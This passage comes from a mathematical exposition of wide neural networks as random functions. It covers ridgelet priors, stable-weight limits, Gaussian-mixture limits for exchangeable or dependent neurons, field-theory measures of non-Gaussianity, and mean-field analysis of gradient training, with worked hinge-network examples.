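The constant depends on the target process, whose mean and kernel must be continuously differentiable. The first two terms arise because the hidden parameters are drawn from Gaussians of finite width, whereas the exact ridgelet formula weights all hidden parameters evenly. The term with D comes from the grid, and the one with N is the Monte Carlo error. This version of the theorem assumes a bounded activation function such as tanh, and a related result covers ReLU.

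For fixed σ_w and σ_b, the Monte Carlo term falls like 1/√N, but the first two terms do not shrink. The whole bound goes to zero only if σ_w and σ_b grow with N, which increases the Monte Carlo term. If we balance the terms and let D grow fast enough, the bound falls like N^(−1/(4d+8)). For a single input (d = 1), this is N^(−1/12), so halving the bound takes 4,096 times as many neurons.

The experiments were less discouraging. With tanh neurons and a smooth target process on (−5, 5), functions from networks of 3,000 neurons looked almost the same as functions from the process. The error fell slowly with N, in line with the 1/√N rate. In one test, Matsubara and colleagues used 43 months of carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa in Hawaii to predict up to 23 months ahead. The target was a Gaussian process with a linear trend and a seasonal cycle. A 500-neuron network with the ridgelet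 prior matched the target's predictions more closely than a network with independent weights did. Another test was to fill in a missing part of an image that had a repeating pattern. Independent weights produced a nearly constant patch, while the ridgelet prior produced something resembling the original.

In these tests, the prior with linked weights already contained the seasonal cycle or the spacing of the pattern, and the prior with independent weights did not. The tests therefore show that linked weights can carry such information, which is what Matsubara and colleagues set out to establish. They do not show that the link helps when no such information is available. With 10,000 units per layer, the construction matched the target process best with one hidden layer, probably because each further layer adds its own discretization error.

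### Infinite variance

If the output weights have infinite variance, as Neal proposed, m and s no longer describe the limit. Der and Lee worked out the resulting processes in *Beyond Gaussian Processes*.

The natural replacements for Gaussian weights are symmetric stable distributions. They have an index α between 0 and 2, where α = 2 is the Gaussian and α = 1 the Cauchy distribution. For α below 2, the probability of a value larger than A falls like A^(−α). The sum of N independent copies has the same distribution as one copy multiplied by N^(1/α), so the network needs a factor of N^(−1/α) in place of 1/√N. For output weights of scale 1 that are independent of the hidden parameters, Der and Lee show that the outputs at inputs x_1, …, x_n tend to a joint distribution with characteristic function

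exp(−E|Σ t_i σ(w·x_i + b)|^α).

The characteristic function, the expected value of exp(i Σ t_i f(x_i)), determines the joint distribution of the outputs f(x_i). For α = 2 the exponent is quadratic in the t_i, so the process is Gaussian. If the output weight is s(w, b) times an independent stable random variable, the same proof works with sσ in place of σ. The factor s then reweights neurons by s^α, or s² in the Gaussian case.

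For hinges on [0,1] with Cauchy output weights, α = 1, so the factor N^(−1/α) is 1/N. The law of large numbers fails because a Cauchy variable has no mean, and the output at x = 1 tends to a Cauchy variable that lies between −1/2 and 1/2 half of the time. Individual neurons stay important at any width. The ratio of the sum of the squared output weights to the largest squared weight is about 2 on average, whereas it is N when the weights are random signs ±1. The slope of the network jumps visibly at the thresholds of a few heavily weighted neurons. With random signs and finite variance, the slope tends to a Brownian motion, which is continuous in x.

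A poor choice of sampling distribution can also cause infinite variance, as the threshold density 2t did earlier. With density 3t² and output weights of 1/(3t²), the average is still the parabola, but because a depends on t, the output weights have tails with α = 3/2, so the sampling error falls like N^(−1/3). With 10,000 neurons, the largest output weight is typically about 155, and its neuron contributes about 0.015 to the output at x = 1. With uniform thresholds and output weights of 1, the whole network's sampling error at x = 1 is only 0.003.

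Favaro, Fortini and Peluchetti (2020), in *Stable behaviour of infinitely wide deep neural networks*, extend the stable limit to deep networks whose layers all widen together. Their conditions exclude ReLU because the calculation needs the average of |σ(z)|^α to be finite, and for a stable variable z the average of |z|^α is infinite. *α-Stable convergence of heavy-tailed infinitely-wide neural networks* (2021) shows that the weights need not be exactly stable, as long as their tails are similar. Lee, Ayed and colleagues (2022) instead give each hidden unit a random variance that all its outgoing weights share. In some regimes the limit is a mixture of Gaussian processes. Some units then keep a non-negligible contribution, and the different outputs of one network stay correlated, unlike in Neal's limit.

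Stable processes are useful for modelling functions with sudden changes. *Wide stable neural networks* (2024) mentions their use in reconstruction problems where sharp edges should be preserved. However, heavy tails do not always change the predicted mean. Der and Lee note that multiplying a Gaussian process by a single random number leaves its predicted mean, given the observations, unchanged. The shape of the predictive distribution does change.

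### How a gradient step creates the link

Training links output weights to hidden parameters from the first step, even if they start out independent. For the squared error and 1/N scaling, the gradient with respect to the input weights of neuron j is

(a_j/N) · average of (f_N(x) − y) σ′(w_j·x + b_j) x over the training data,

where σ′ now denotes the derivative of σ and y is the target value. Every neuron's input weights therefore move by an amount proportional to its own output weight.

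For example, start with hinges that have uniform thresholds and coin-flip signs, and train only the thresholds, on the target x²/2 with x uniform on [0,1]. A very wide network starts with an output close to zero. If the step size is ηN, one gradient step moves each threshold from t to

t − a η(1 − t³)/6.

Hinges with positive output weights move left and become active earlier, while those with negative weights move right. For η = 0.6, the limiting output at x = 1 rises from 0 to 0.075, compared with a target of 0.5. The output weights are still positive or negative with equal probability, and everything the network has learned so far is in the dependence between a and t, so shuffling the weights among the neurons would return the limiting function to zero.

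Training the output weights creates a link more directly. With the thresholds fixed, one step adds to each output weight

m(t) = η ∫ₜ¹ (x²/2)(x − t) dx = η(1/8 − t/6 + t⁴/24).

This has the form of a ridgelet transform, with the activation function as the filter. The output at x = 1 is now 0.036η. Scrambling would leave 0.025η of this, because the average output weight is no longer zero.

With many inputs, the gradient has an even simpler structure. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (2022) proves that in its setting the first gradient of the input weights is close to a matrix of rank one that carries information about the training labels. *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (2026) uses this result to write the input weights after one step as

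W_1 = W_0 + c η a_0 β̂ᵀ + a small remainder,

where the rows of W_0 are the initial input weights, a_0 lists the initial output weights and c is a constant. All neurons move along the same direction β̂, each by an amount proportional to its output weight. A single step therefore learns only one direction, even if the target depends on several. The gradient of the second step is no longer close to rank one and aligns with a new set of directions.

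Some analyses remove this dependence by assumption. In *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* (2024), all output weights start at the same value, so the first step cannot make a depend on w. Dependence can arise only afterwards, when ridge regression fits the output weights.

### Links in Bayesian posteriors

Under 1/√N scaling, a network can fit a fixed amount of data with output weights that depend on the hidden parameters only to order 1/√N, as in the signed-hinge example. Under 1/N scaling, it has to learn a dependence of order one. *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks* (van Meegen and Sompolinsky, 2024) derives the posterior distribution of single neurons under 1/N scaling, as the width, the number of inputs and the number of training examples P grow together. Under the prior, all weights are independent Gaussians,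 and the variance of the output weights shrinks as P grows.

For linear and sigmoidal networks with one hidden layer, the posterior factorizes over neurons into

P(a) P(z | a),

where z lists the inputs to a neuron's activation function on all the training examples. The neurons are thus independent in this limit, but a and z are linked within each neuron. The form of the link depends on the activation function.

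In linear networks with one output, a neuron's output weight a is Gaussian with mean zero and some variance U. Given a, the neuron's responses z to the training inputs are Gaussian with mean ya/U, where y lists the training targets. The network's output on the training data is the average of az, which is y · E[a²]/U = y, so the fit is exact. Because a and z both have mean zero, shuffling the output weights among the neurons would reduce the output to zero. Yet the posterior mean prediction is the same as in the Gaussian process limit, and only the variance around it is smaller. Output weights can therefore depend strongly on the hidden parameters even when the mean prediction matches that of a network that learns no features.

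In networks with a sigmoidal activation function, the output weights take only a few distinct values. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky tested this with 500 neurons on 500 examples in three classes. Almost all the neurons fell into groups, each active for two of the three classes. Neurons active for classes 0 and 1, for example, had positive output weights for these classes and a negative one for class 2. Many neurons share each pattern, so a random sample of the neurons would still resemble the network.

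In ReLU networks, by contrast, most neurons had the same output weight and carried little information about the task. In the three-class test, three outlier neurons, one for each class, produced almost all of the output. An outlier's output weight and response are both of order √N, so their product is still of order 1 after division by N. Single neurons therefore dominate the output, as they do with infinite-variance weights, even though the prior is Gaussian. The outliers are not drawn from the same distribution as the other neurons, so the sampled-neuron view does not apply to this network.

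On 100 images of the digits 0, 1 and 2 from MNIST, all three kinds of network had lower test error than the corresponding Gaussian process, mainly because their predictions varied less. On 100 images from three classes of CIFAR-10, the groups of sigmoidal neurons were clear on the training images but disappeared on test images. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky note that their regularization, which depends on the size of the dataset, is uncommon in practice and seems crucial for these patterns. Ordinary trained networks may therefore have weaker or less regular links.

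### When a wide network is a Gaussian process

If the neurons are independent draws from a fixed distribution with finite variance, the network's fluctuation around its mean tends to a Gaussian process as width grows, whether or not the output weight a is linked to (w, b). Under 1/√N scaling, the output itself tends to a zero-mean Gaussian process only if the function E[mσ] is also zero, which width alone does not ensure. In the example with linked signs, adding neurons increases the mean while the standard deviation stays the same, so the network becomes less like a zero-mean process.

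Guo argues that in a network with one hidden layer, the output can still be a Gaussian process when a neuron's output weight a depends on its hidden parameters (w, b). This is correct, but the dependence changes the mean and kernel of the process. Guo also applies the argument to the Monte Carlo average (1/N) Σ a_j σ(w_j·x + b_j), claiming that the mean and variance of a_j/N are both proportional to 1/N. For a fixed distribution of neurons, however, the variance of a_j/N is proportional to 1/N², so the average tends to a deterministic function as N grows. A random limit would require the variance of the output weights to grow in proportion to N.

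Even a very weak dependence between a neuron's output weight and its hidden parameters can break the zero-mean limit. For hinges with signs ±1, let ρ be the correlation between the sign and the hinge's response at x = 1. Under 1/√N scaling, the ratio of the output's mean to its standard deviation is about ρ√N/2 when ρ is small. With 10,000 neurons, a correlation of 0.02 makes the two equal. Independent signs and thresholds would produce a sample correlation of about 0.01 by chance, so the dependence would be hard to see in a scatter plot of the weights.

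Scrambling the output weights of a trained network is a more sensitive test, but with ReLU neurons the result depends on how the weights are scaled. Suppose half of the hinges in the running example have input weight 1 and output weight 1, and the other half have input weight 2, a doubled bias and output weight 1/2. Each neuron then contributes a hinge of slope 1, and the average contribution is the parabola. After scrambling, the limiting function is the average output weight, 3/4, times the average hidden response, which is 3/2 times the parabola. The result is 9/8 times the parabola. Rescaling every neuron to input weights of length 1 before scrambling removes this effect.

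## When neurons depend on one another

The limit theorems so far require the neurons to be independent of one another, though each neuron's output weight may depend on its own hidden parameters. Without that independence, a wide network may not be approximately Gaussian, and its error may not shrink like 1/√N. But for many kinds of dependence, the earlier theorems still apply once we condition on a shared random quantity.

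### Exchangeable neurons

Neurons are exchangeable if shuffling them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one parameter measure are exchangeable, but exchangeable neurons can also be dependent. For example, a single coin toss could decide whether the thresholds of a hinge network are all drawn uniformly from [0, 1] or all drawn uniformly from [0, 1/2]. These neurons are exchangeable, but if one threshold is above 1/2, the others must also have been drawn uniformly from [0, 1].

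De Finetti's 1937 theorem shows that for every infinite exchangeable sequence of neurons, there is a random parameter measure M such that, given M, the neurons are independent draws from M. In the example, the coin toss determines M. The ridgelet prior has the same structure, because its neurons are independent once the function g is fixed. *Convergence of Neural Networks to Gaussian Mixture Distribution* (Asao, Sakamoto and Takagi, 2022) uses the theorem to study wide networks.

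Under 1/N scaling, the law of large numbers applies for each M, so f_N converges to the random function f_M. In the example, the output at x = 1 tends to 1/2 or to 3/4, depending on the toss, and never to the overall mean of 5/8. Writing φ_1 and φ_2 for the contributions of two neurons, we have for any exchangeable neurons

Var f_N(x) = (1/N) Var φ_1(x) + (1 − 1/N) Cov(φ_1(x), φ_2(x)).

The first term shrinks with width, but the second tends to the covariance, which is 1/64 here. The dependence is visible only across several networks, because the thresholds in any single network look like independent draws from one of the two uniform distributions.

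De Finetti's theorem requires a sequence that could go on forever. In such a sequence the covariance above equals the variance of f_M(x), so it cannot be negative, but in a finite network it can be. For example, a network of hinges with uniform thresholds can have exactly half its signs equal to +1 and half equal to −1, in random order. With independent signs, the network under 1/√N scaling was the sum of a bridge-like part and the parabola multiplied by the surplus of one sign. Balancing the signs removes the parabola term, so the limit is an integrated Brownian bridge instead of an integrated Brownian motion, and the variance at x = 1 is 1/12 instead of 1/3. The correlation between any two signs is only −1/(N − 1), about −0.0001 for 10,000 neurons, but there are so many pairs that together they reduce the variance by three quarters.

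### A shared scale

Let X_1, X_2, … be the contributions of infinitely many exchangeable neurons at one input. Asao and colleagues prove that if the X_j are uncorrelated and have mean zero and finite variance, then (1/√N) Σ X_j tends to a mixture of zero-mean Gaussians. They fix M, apply the ordinary central limit theorem, and then average over M. For several inputs, the same argument gives a mixture of Gaussian processes. A sample from this mixture is generated by drawing a kernel at random and then drawing a function from the Gaussian process with that kernel.

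For example, we can multiply all the output weights of the signed hinge network by the same random number S, where S² is 1/2 or 3/2 with equal probability. Given S, the network tends to an integrated Brownian motion multiplied by S. Since S² has mean 1, the variance at x = 1 is still 1/3. But the mean of S⁴ is 5/4, so the fourth moment of the limit is 5/4 times that of a Gaussian with the same variance. The excess kurtosis is therefore 3 · 5/4 − 3 = 0.75.

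At finite width it is 0.75 − 1.5/N. If each neuron instead has its own independent copy of S, it is −0.75/N.

| N | Excess kurtosis at x = 1, one shared S | Excess kurtosis at x = 1, a separate S for each neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| 4 | 0.375 | −0.188 |
| 100 | 0.735 | −0.0075 |
| 10,000 | 0.750 | −0.000075 |

The output weights have the same distribution in both columns, and any two of them are uncorrelated, but their squares are all equal to S² in the first column and independent in the second. In general, Asao and colleagues show that, if fourth moments are finite, the limit is Gaussian exactly when X_1² and X_2² are uncorrelated.

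### Dependence that fades with width

Some dependent weights satisfy this criterion in the limit. Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2023), in *Beyond IID Weights*, prove that deep networks still tend to a Gaussian process if the weight matrices after the first layer are "pseudo-iid". Such a matrix has the following properties:

- Shuffling its rows or its columns leaves its distribution unchanged.
- Its entries have mean zero, are uncorrelated, and have variance σ²/n, where n is the number of incoming weights per unit.
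- The eighth moment of any fixed weighted sum of a row is of the same order as for independent weights.
- The squares of entries in different columns become uncorrelated as n grows, after rescaling.

The first layer still needs independent weights, because the number of inputs does not grow. Whether all four conditions are necessary is an open question.

Orthogonal matrices, a common choice for starting weights, are one example. A row of a large random orthogonal matrix is a random point on a sphere, so its squared entries have a fixed sum and the entries depend on one another. If the hinge network takes its output weights from such a row, scaled so that their squares sum to N, its excess kurtosis at x = 1 is −3.6/(N + 2). This goes to zero at the usual rate, whereas the shared scale S fails the last condition at every width. The balanced signs fail the second condition because they are slightly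 correlated. Their limit is still Gaussian but has a different kernel.

The theorem also covers low-rank matrices and some structured sparse matrices, whose zeros follow a regular pattern. Both kinds save computation. Nait Saada and colleagues build a low-rank matrix as a product CP, where the r columns of C are a random orthonormal basis of an r-dimensional space and P has independent entries. Given C, the weights entering one unit are independent, but they have a shared random scale proportional to the length of that unit's row of C. In a very wide layer, the squared scale divided by its mean has variance 2/r, which gives an excess kurtosis of 6/r. A fixed rank of 8 therefore gives an excess kurtosis of 0.75, the same as the two-valued S, and the limit is Gaussian only if the rank grows with the width.

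### The random layer below

In deep networks, a shared scale arises even if all the weights are independent. Two units in the second hidden layer depend on each other only through the first-layer outputs they share. Large first-layer outputs tend to make both units large in absolute value.

Vladimirova, Arbel and Girard (2021), in *Dependence between Bayesian neural network units*, prove that the inputs to the activation functions of two units are uncorrelated if the weights are, and derive the sign of their dependence. Given a threshold for each input, the probability that both inputs exceed their thresholds is at least the product of the separate probabilities if the thresholds have the same sign, and at most that product if they have opposite signs. Two standard rank correlations, Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho, are both zero, so neither detects the dependence. In simulations with 2,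 5 and 10 units per layer, the dependence weakened as the layers got wider.

For ReLU units with Gaussian weights and no biases, we can calculate the size of the effect. Suppose the first hidden layer has n units, and let S² be the average of their squared outputs divided by its expected value. S² has variance 5/n. The squared inputs to two second-layer units then have a correlation of 5/(2n + 15), which is 0.14 for n = 10 and 0.023 for n = 100.

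Widening only the second hidden layer does not remove this effect. Given the first layer, the output becomes Gaussian, with a variance proportional to S², so its overall excess kurtosis tends to 15/n. With 20 units in the first layer, this is again 0.75. Asao and colleagues prove the general result for networks in which only the last hidden layer widens, assuming weights and biases with finite moments and an activation function bounded by a polynomial. In their simulations, which agreed with this result, the output came closer to a Gaussian as the last layer widened, but the condition for an exactly Gaussian limit did not seem to hold. This problem does not arise in the Gaussian process limits for deep networks described earlier, because all the hidden layers become wide.

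### A random variance for each unit

People who want sparse networks often use the per-unit random variances mentioned earlier. *Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (Lee, Ayed and colleagues, 2022) determines when such networks have a Gaussian limit. The weight from unit j to output k is √λ_j V_jk, where the V_jk are independent Gaussians and the variances λ_j are independent of one another. Weights leaving the same unit are dependent because they share λ_j. In a network with one hidden layer and one output, each unit has only one outgoing weight, so the neurons remain independent.

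The theorem assumes that the sum of the λ_j tends to a finite random variable Λ as the width grows. Any such limit is a constant plus a random collection of positive jumps. The Lévy measure of Λ gives the expected number of jumps in each range of sizes, and each jump corresponds to a unit whose variance does not go to zero. If no layer has jumps, the random kernel converges to a fixed one and the network's limit is a Gaussian process. If at least one layer has jumps, the kernel stays random and the network's limit is a mixture of Gaussian processes.

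The table shows five cases for ReLU networks with one hidden layer of N units. The expected sum of the variances tends to 2 in the first four and is infinite in the last.

| Variance of each unit | Limiting distribution of the output at one input |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2/N | Gaussian |
| Inverse gamma with mean 2/N | Gaussian |
| 1 with probability 2/N, otherwise 0 | Compound Poisson |
| Beta(1/N, 1/2) | Normal-gamma |
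| π²U²/N², with U half-Cauchy | Cauchy |

Random variances alone are therefore not enough to produce a mixture. Some popular priors, including the one behind the group lasso penalty, are equivalent to independent Gaussian weights at infinite width. In the last three cases, removing a fixed fraction of the units, starting with those that have the smallest variances, has a negligible effect on a sufficiently wide network.

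With hinges on [0,1] and the variances in the third row, the number of active neurons is approximately Poisson with mean 2, no matter how large N is. About 13.5% of the time no neuron is active, so the output is zero everywhere. If the V are standard Gaussians, the excess kurtosis at x = 1 tends to 2.7 as N grows. The neurons in this one-output network are independent, but their distribution changes with N in a way that the ordinary central limit theorem does not cover.

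### Updating a mixture with data

Observations update the Gaussian process for each kernel in a mixture and shift probability towards the kernels under which the data are most likely. Suppose the output of the network with the shared scale S is observed to be 3/2 at x = 1, without noise. As Der and Lee noted, a common random factor does not change the predicted mean, which is 0.469 at x = 0.5. But the probability that S² = 3/2 rises from 50% to 98%, so the predicted standard deviation is 0.116 instead of 0.095. With a single Gaussian process of known kernel, the predicted standard deviation does not depend on the observed value.

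*Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (Apollonio, Franzina and Torrisi, 2025) derives the posterior for the model of Lee and colleagues when the data have Gaussian noise. In the infinite-width limit, the posterior is a Gaussian mixture under a reweighted probability measure, and the different outputs are dependent and no longer identically distributed. The theorem requires the random covariance matrix at the training inputs to be invertible, and the paper gives conditions that ensure this. The hinges with a Poisson number of active neurons do not meet this requirement, because the rank of their covariance matrix is at most the number of active neurons. At three inputs, the matrix is singular at least 68% of the time.

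Both papers let the layers widen one after another. Lee and colleagues fixed the order, while Apollonio and colleagues give conditions under which it does not matter. They also cite an earlier theorem in which the variance shared by a whole layer and the noise variance have an inverse-gamma prior, and the posterior tends to a Student-t process. The limit would be a Gaussian process if each unit had its own inverse-gamma variance, because separate variances average out and a shared one can't.

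### Two sources of non-Gaussianity

Physicists have studied the same effects using field theory, which also deals with random functions. A Gaussian process corresponds to a free field, one without interactions, and departures from it correspond to interactions. Demirtas, Halverson and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Network Field Theories*, trace these departures mainly to finite width and broken independence. They also treat neurons that are not identically distributed. They measure the departures with the connected four-point function. For a random function f whose first and third moments are zero, this is

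G_c(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4) = E[f_1 f_2 f_3 f_4] − E[f_1 f_2]E[f_3 f_4] − E[f_1 f_3]E[f_2 f_4] − E[f_1 f_4]E[f_2 f_3],

where f_i = f(x_i). It is zero for every zero-mean Gaussian process. When all four inputs are equal, it is the excess kurtosis times the squared variance.

Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, shows that for independent neurons whose output weights have mean zero, the connected four-point function shrinks like 1/N under 1/√N scaling, as the excess kurtosis at a single input does. This function is the expected product of the network's outputs at four inputs, minus the three products of pairwise expectations. The terms in the expected product that involve two different neurons cancel against the three products, apart from a remainder of order 1/N, and the terms that involve only one neuron are also of order 1/N.

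Broken independence can prevent this. In an example by Demirtas and colleagues, a_j h_j is the contribution of neuron j, and the a_j are independent standard Gaussians. With probability α, all the hidden responses h_j contain the same standard Gaussian number H in addition to their own independent noise. Otherwise they are only independent noise. The four-point function of the output is

9α − 3α² + (6 + 12α)/N.

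For α = 0.1, the part due to dependence is 0.87 and the part due to finite width is 7.2/N, so dependence is the larger part when there are nine or more neurons. This is another mixture of the kind in de Finetti's theorem, because the neurons are independent given H and the choice between the two cases.

Dependence can also be too weak to matter. In another example, Demirtas and colleagues couple all the input weights of a network of cosine units. To first order in the coupling strength, this changes the four-point function only by order 1/N², which is smaller than the finite-width effect. They also use dependence to construct an infinitely wide network that reproduces φ⁴ theory, a standard interacting field theory.

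A network can have a zero four-point function without being Gaussian. With two neurons and the shared scale S, the excess kurtosis at x = 1 is exactly zero, but the output never exceeds √3 in absolute value.

### Approximating a finite network by a mixture

Mixtures can also approximate finite networks directly. Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes*, do this for networks with random weights, including Bayesian networks after approximate training. In the main version of the method, the weights within a layer are jointly Gaussian and may be correlated, while different layers are independent. For a chosen finite set of inputs, the method works through the network layer by layer:

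1. It computes the distribution of the inputs to the first layer's activation functions, which is Gaussian.
2. It replaces this distribution with finitely many points, each of which receives the probability of the region closest to it.
3. It applies the activation function to each point.
4. It combines each point with the random weights of the next layer. Each point gives one Gaussian, so together they form a mixture.
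5. It merges similar components to keep the mixture small, then returns to step 2 for the next layer.

Steps 2 to 4 use the same idea as the analysis of deep networks above. The next layer is Gaussian once the layer below is fixed, and a finite sum replaces the average over that random layer.

Each approximation has an error bound in the 2-Wasserstein distance, the smallest root-mean-square difference achievable by pairing draws from two distributions. When m evenly spaced points replace a standard Gaussian, the squared distance is at most about 4(log m)/m², plus a smaller term. With 100 points, the distance is at most 0.047. Adams and colleagues combine the bounds from all the steps and prove that the total can be made as small as desired with enough points and components. In their experiments, relatively small mixtures were usually accurate, but deeper networks required more computation.

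Large enough Gaussian mixtures can approximate any continuous distribution, so a good fit is not evidence that the neurons are exchangeable. The method describes how outputs vary when the weights are random, and does not test whether the neurons inside one trained network, with its weights fixed, resemble independent draws.

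## What gradient training does to the sample

The neurons are independent at initialization, but training couples them because each neuron's update depends on the error of the whole network. In a wide network, any few neurons stay almost independent, but small coordinated shifts across all the neurons can change the sampling error and can even remove it at the training inputs.

### Neurons as interacting particles

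Write φ_θ(x) = a σ(w·x + b) for the contribution of a neuron with parameters θ, and let the loss be half the average squared error on the training data. Under 1/N scaling each neuron's gradient is of order 1/N, so multiplying the learning rate by N makes neurons move at a speed that does not depend on the width. With very small steps, training becomes a continuous motion in training time τ:

dθ_j/dτ = −∇V(θ_j, μ_N), where V(θ, μ) is the average of (f_μ(x) − y) φ_θ(x) over the training data.

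Training moves each neuron downhill on a function V that depends on the whole network. Chen and colleagues write V as the sum of two terms. The first is the average of −y φ_θ(x) over the data, which is low where the neuron's response resembles the target. The second is the average of φ_θ(x) φ_θ′(x) over the data and all neurons θ′, which is high where other neurons already respond in the same way. The neurons therefore behave like particles that are attracted to the target and repel one another when their contributions are similar.

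Training moves neurons but does not create or destroy them. The parameter measure therefore obeys a continuity equation, like the density of a fluid:

∂μ/∂τ = ∇·(μ ∇V(θ, μ)).

The empirical measure of a finite network solves this equation, in a sense that allows point masses. So does the mean-field limit, the deterministic path of the parameter measure as N goes to infinity. They differ only in their starting point. The finite network starts from N neurons drawn from μ_0, the distribution of the starting weights, while the limit starts from μ_0 itself. If every step uses all the training data, the initial draw is the only source of randomness.

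### Propagation of chaos

*Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* (Glasgow, Wu and Bruna, 2025) pairs each neuron with an imaginary copy that starts at the same point. The copy moves in the landscape of the infinitely wide network, which is the same for every draw, so its path depends only on its own starting point. At time τ, the N copies are therefore exactly N independent draws from the mean-field measure μ_τ.

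The real neurons move in the landscape of the finite network, which initially differs from the infinite one by an amount of order 1/√N. If the landscape is smooth, the gap between a neuron and its copy stays of this order over any fixed training time. For any ten neurons, the gaps therefore vanish as N grows, and the neurons' joint distribution tends to that of ten independent draws from μ_τ. This property is called propagation of chaos, a term from the theory of gases, where chaos means independence between particles.

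Even when propagation of chaos holds, the whole network's error can differ from that of an independent sample. One common error moves all the neurons, so their deviations from an independent sample are coordinated. If N neurons each shift by about 1/√N in directions that change the output the same way, the average also changes by about 1/√N, which is as large as the sampling error.

### Limit theorems for stochastic gradient descent

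In practice, a training step uses only a few examples. In *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks*, Sirignano and Spiliopoulos study stochastic gradient descent with one new example per step. Each step moves a neuron by order 1/N, so the number of steps must grow in proportion to the width N. After Nτ steps, the empirical measure converges to the mean-field limit μ_τ as N grows, which is a law of large numbers for training.

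They also prove a central limit theorem. Over any fixed training period, the difference between the empirical measure and μ_τ, multiplied by √N, tends to a Gaussian process. This randomness comes from both the initial draw and the order of the examples. The examples contribute a random part of order 1/N at each step, and over Nτ steps these parts add up to order √(Nτ)/N, or 1/√N for fixed τ. Averaging over neurons does not reduce the randomness from the examples, because the same examples move all the neurons.

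The theorems require bounded data, bounded starting weights and a bounded activation function with bounded derivatives of every order, so they cover tanh but not ReLU.

In *Law of large numbers and central limit theorem*, Descours, Guillin and colleagues (2022) extend both theorems to steps that use a batch of examples. They also add independent Gaussian noise ε/N^β to every neuron at every step, because such noise can help training escape saddle points. The law of large numbers holds for β > 1/2 and the central limit theorem for β > 3/4.

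Both thresholds depend on how much the noise spreads the neurons out. The noise points in different directions in different neurons, so it mostly cancels in the average, but the spreading does not cancel. The mean squared weight grows by order N^(−2β) per step, or τN^(1−2β) after Nτ steps. This growth goes to zero as N increases if β > 1/2, and it is negligible next to the sampling error, which is of order N^(−1/2), only if β > 3/4.

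When β = 3/4, the spreading is of the same order as the sampling error. For neurons with a single parameter, Descours and colleagues show that the fluctuation of the mean squared weight then contains an extra term, τE[ε²], which grows linearly with training time. In simulations with 20,000 neurons, the fluctuations for different β above 3/4 agreed with one another, while those for β at or below 3/4 deviated from them.

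Descours and colleagues say that the variance diverges with time when β = 3/4 and conclude that the network's predictions are unstable. The theorem supports a weaker claim, because the extra term is the same in every training run and so describes how widely the weights spread within a network, not how much the runs differ. Other terms in the equation could also offset the extra term, and the theorem concerns the squared weights rather than the network's output.

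The variance that comes from the random choice of examples is inversely proportional to the batch size, while the variance from the initial draw does not depend on it. In two experiments, one with simulated data and one with ReLU networks on MNIST, summaries of the trained weights varied less between runs when the batches were larger. The theory does not cover the MNIST networks.

### Resampling and response

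Chen and colleagues determine whether training makes the sampling error larger or smaller, which does not follow from the central limit theorem alone. Their result covers training that uses all the data at every step. They split the limiting fluctuation g_τ(x) of the output into two terms.

The resampling term is the fluctuation of the imaginary copies. Since the copies are independent draws from μ_τ, it has the same distribution as the fluctuation of a fresh sample from μ_τ. The response term comes from the gaps between the neurons and their copies. Writing ḡ_τ for the resampling term, we have

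g_τ(x) = ḡ_τ(x) − ∫₀^τ (average of Γ_{τ,s}(x, x′) g_s(x′) over training inputs x′) ds.

The factor Γ_{τ,s}(x, x′) measures how strongly a correction made at time s for an error at x′ affects the output at x at time τ. The minus sign appears because gradient descent moves the output in the direction opposite to the error. If the network's initial output at a training input is too high, training lowers it.

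The running example shows both terms. Take hinges with uniform thresholds t_j and output weights a_j that start at 1, and train only the output weights on a single example, the value 1/2 at x = 1. The infinitely wide network already computes x²/2 and fits the example, so it never changes and the resampling term is constant. A finite network starts with some error e = f_N(1) − 1/2, and its output weights change at the rate

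da_j/dτ = −e(1 − t_j).

The error therefore shrinks at a rate of e times the average of (1 − t_j)², which is close to e/3 in a wide network. It falls like exp(−τ/3), and the final output weights are about 1 − 3e(0)(1 − t_j), where e(0) is the initial error. Averaging the hinges with these weights gives the final fluctuation for x in [0,1]:

g_∞(x) = g_0(x) − (3x²/2 − x³/2) g_0(1).

| x | Standard deviation of the fluctuation, fresh draws | Standard deviation of the fluctuation, after training |
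|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.065 | 0.051 |
| 0.50 | 0.161 | 0.090 |
| 0.75 | 0.248 | 0.077 |
| 1.00 | 0.289 | 0 |
| 2.00 | 0.289 | 0.433 |

Training removes the fluctuation at the training input, x = 1, and reduces it at smaller inputs. At x = 2, outside the interval, all hinges are active, so the initial fluctuation is the same as at x = 1. But training changes the output 2.5 times as much there, which overcorrects and leaves a fluctuation of the opposite sign, 50% larger than the initial one.

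The effect of training is hard to see in individual neurons. With 10,000 neurons, a typical initial error is 0.003, and correcting it changes each output weight by at most about 0.009. After training, every network outputs exactly 1/2 at x = 1, so the contributions of any two neurons at that input have the same small negative correlation, −1/(N − 1), as the balanced signs described earlier. Propagation of chaos therefore holds, even though the trained network has no sampling error at this input.

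### Long training and fresh draws

Chen and colleagues first consider a network whose neurons start as draws from the final measure μ_∞, as the hinges did. The infinitely wide network then stands still. If μ_∞ is a local minimum, Γ is positive semidefinite, which means that its feedback cannot increase the total squared fluctuation at the training inputs. Multiplying the equation above by g_τ, averaging over the training inputs and integrating over time gives

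∫ ‖g_τ‖² dτ ≤ ∫ (average of g_τ ḡ_∞) dτ.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the long-run time average of E‖g_τ‖² is at most E‖ḡ_∞‖². This bound is the sampling error of fresh draws from μ_∞, which the variance identity for independent neurons gives exactly. So even if we could sample neurons from the final distribution, training them would still be worthwhile.

Ordinary training starts elsewhere, so the same bound needs further conditions. Without regularization, the bound holds if the infinitely wide network eventually fits the training data exactly and its loss L falls fast enough that ∫ τ √L dτ is finite. In this case, for networks with trainable output weights, Chen and colleagues also prove that the time average of E‖g_τ‖² tends to zero, so the fluctuations at the training inputs vanish at the 1/√N scale. The 2022 version of their paper corrects an error in an earlier version of this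 theorem.

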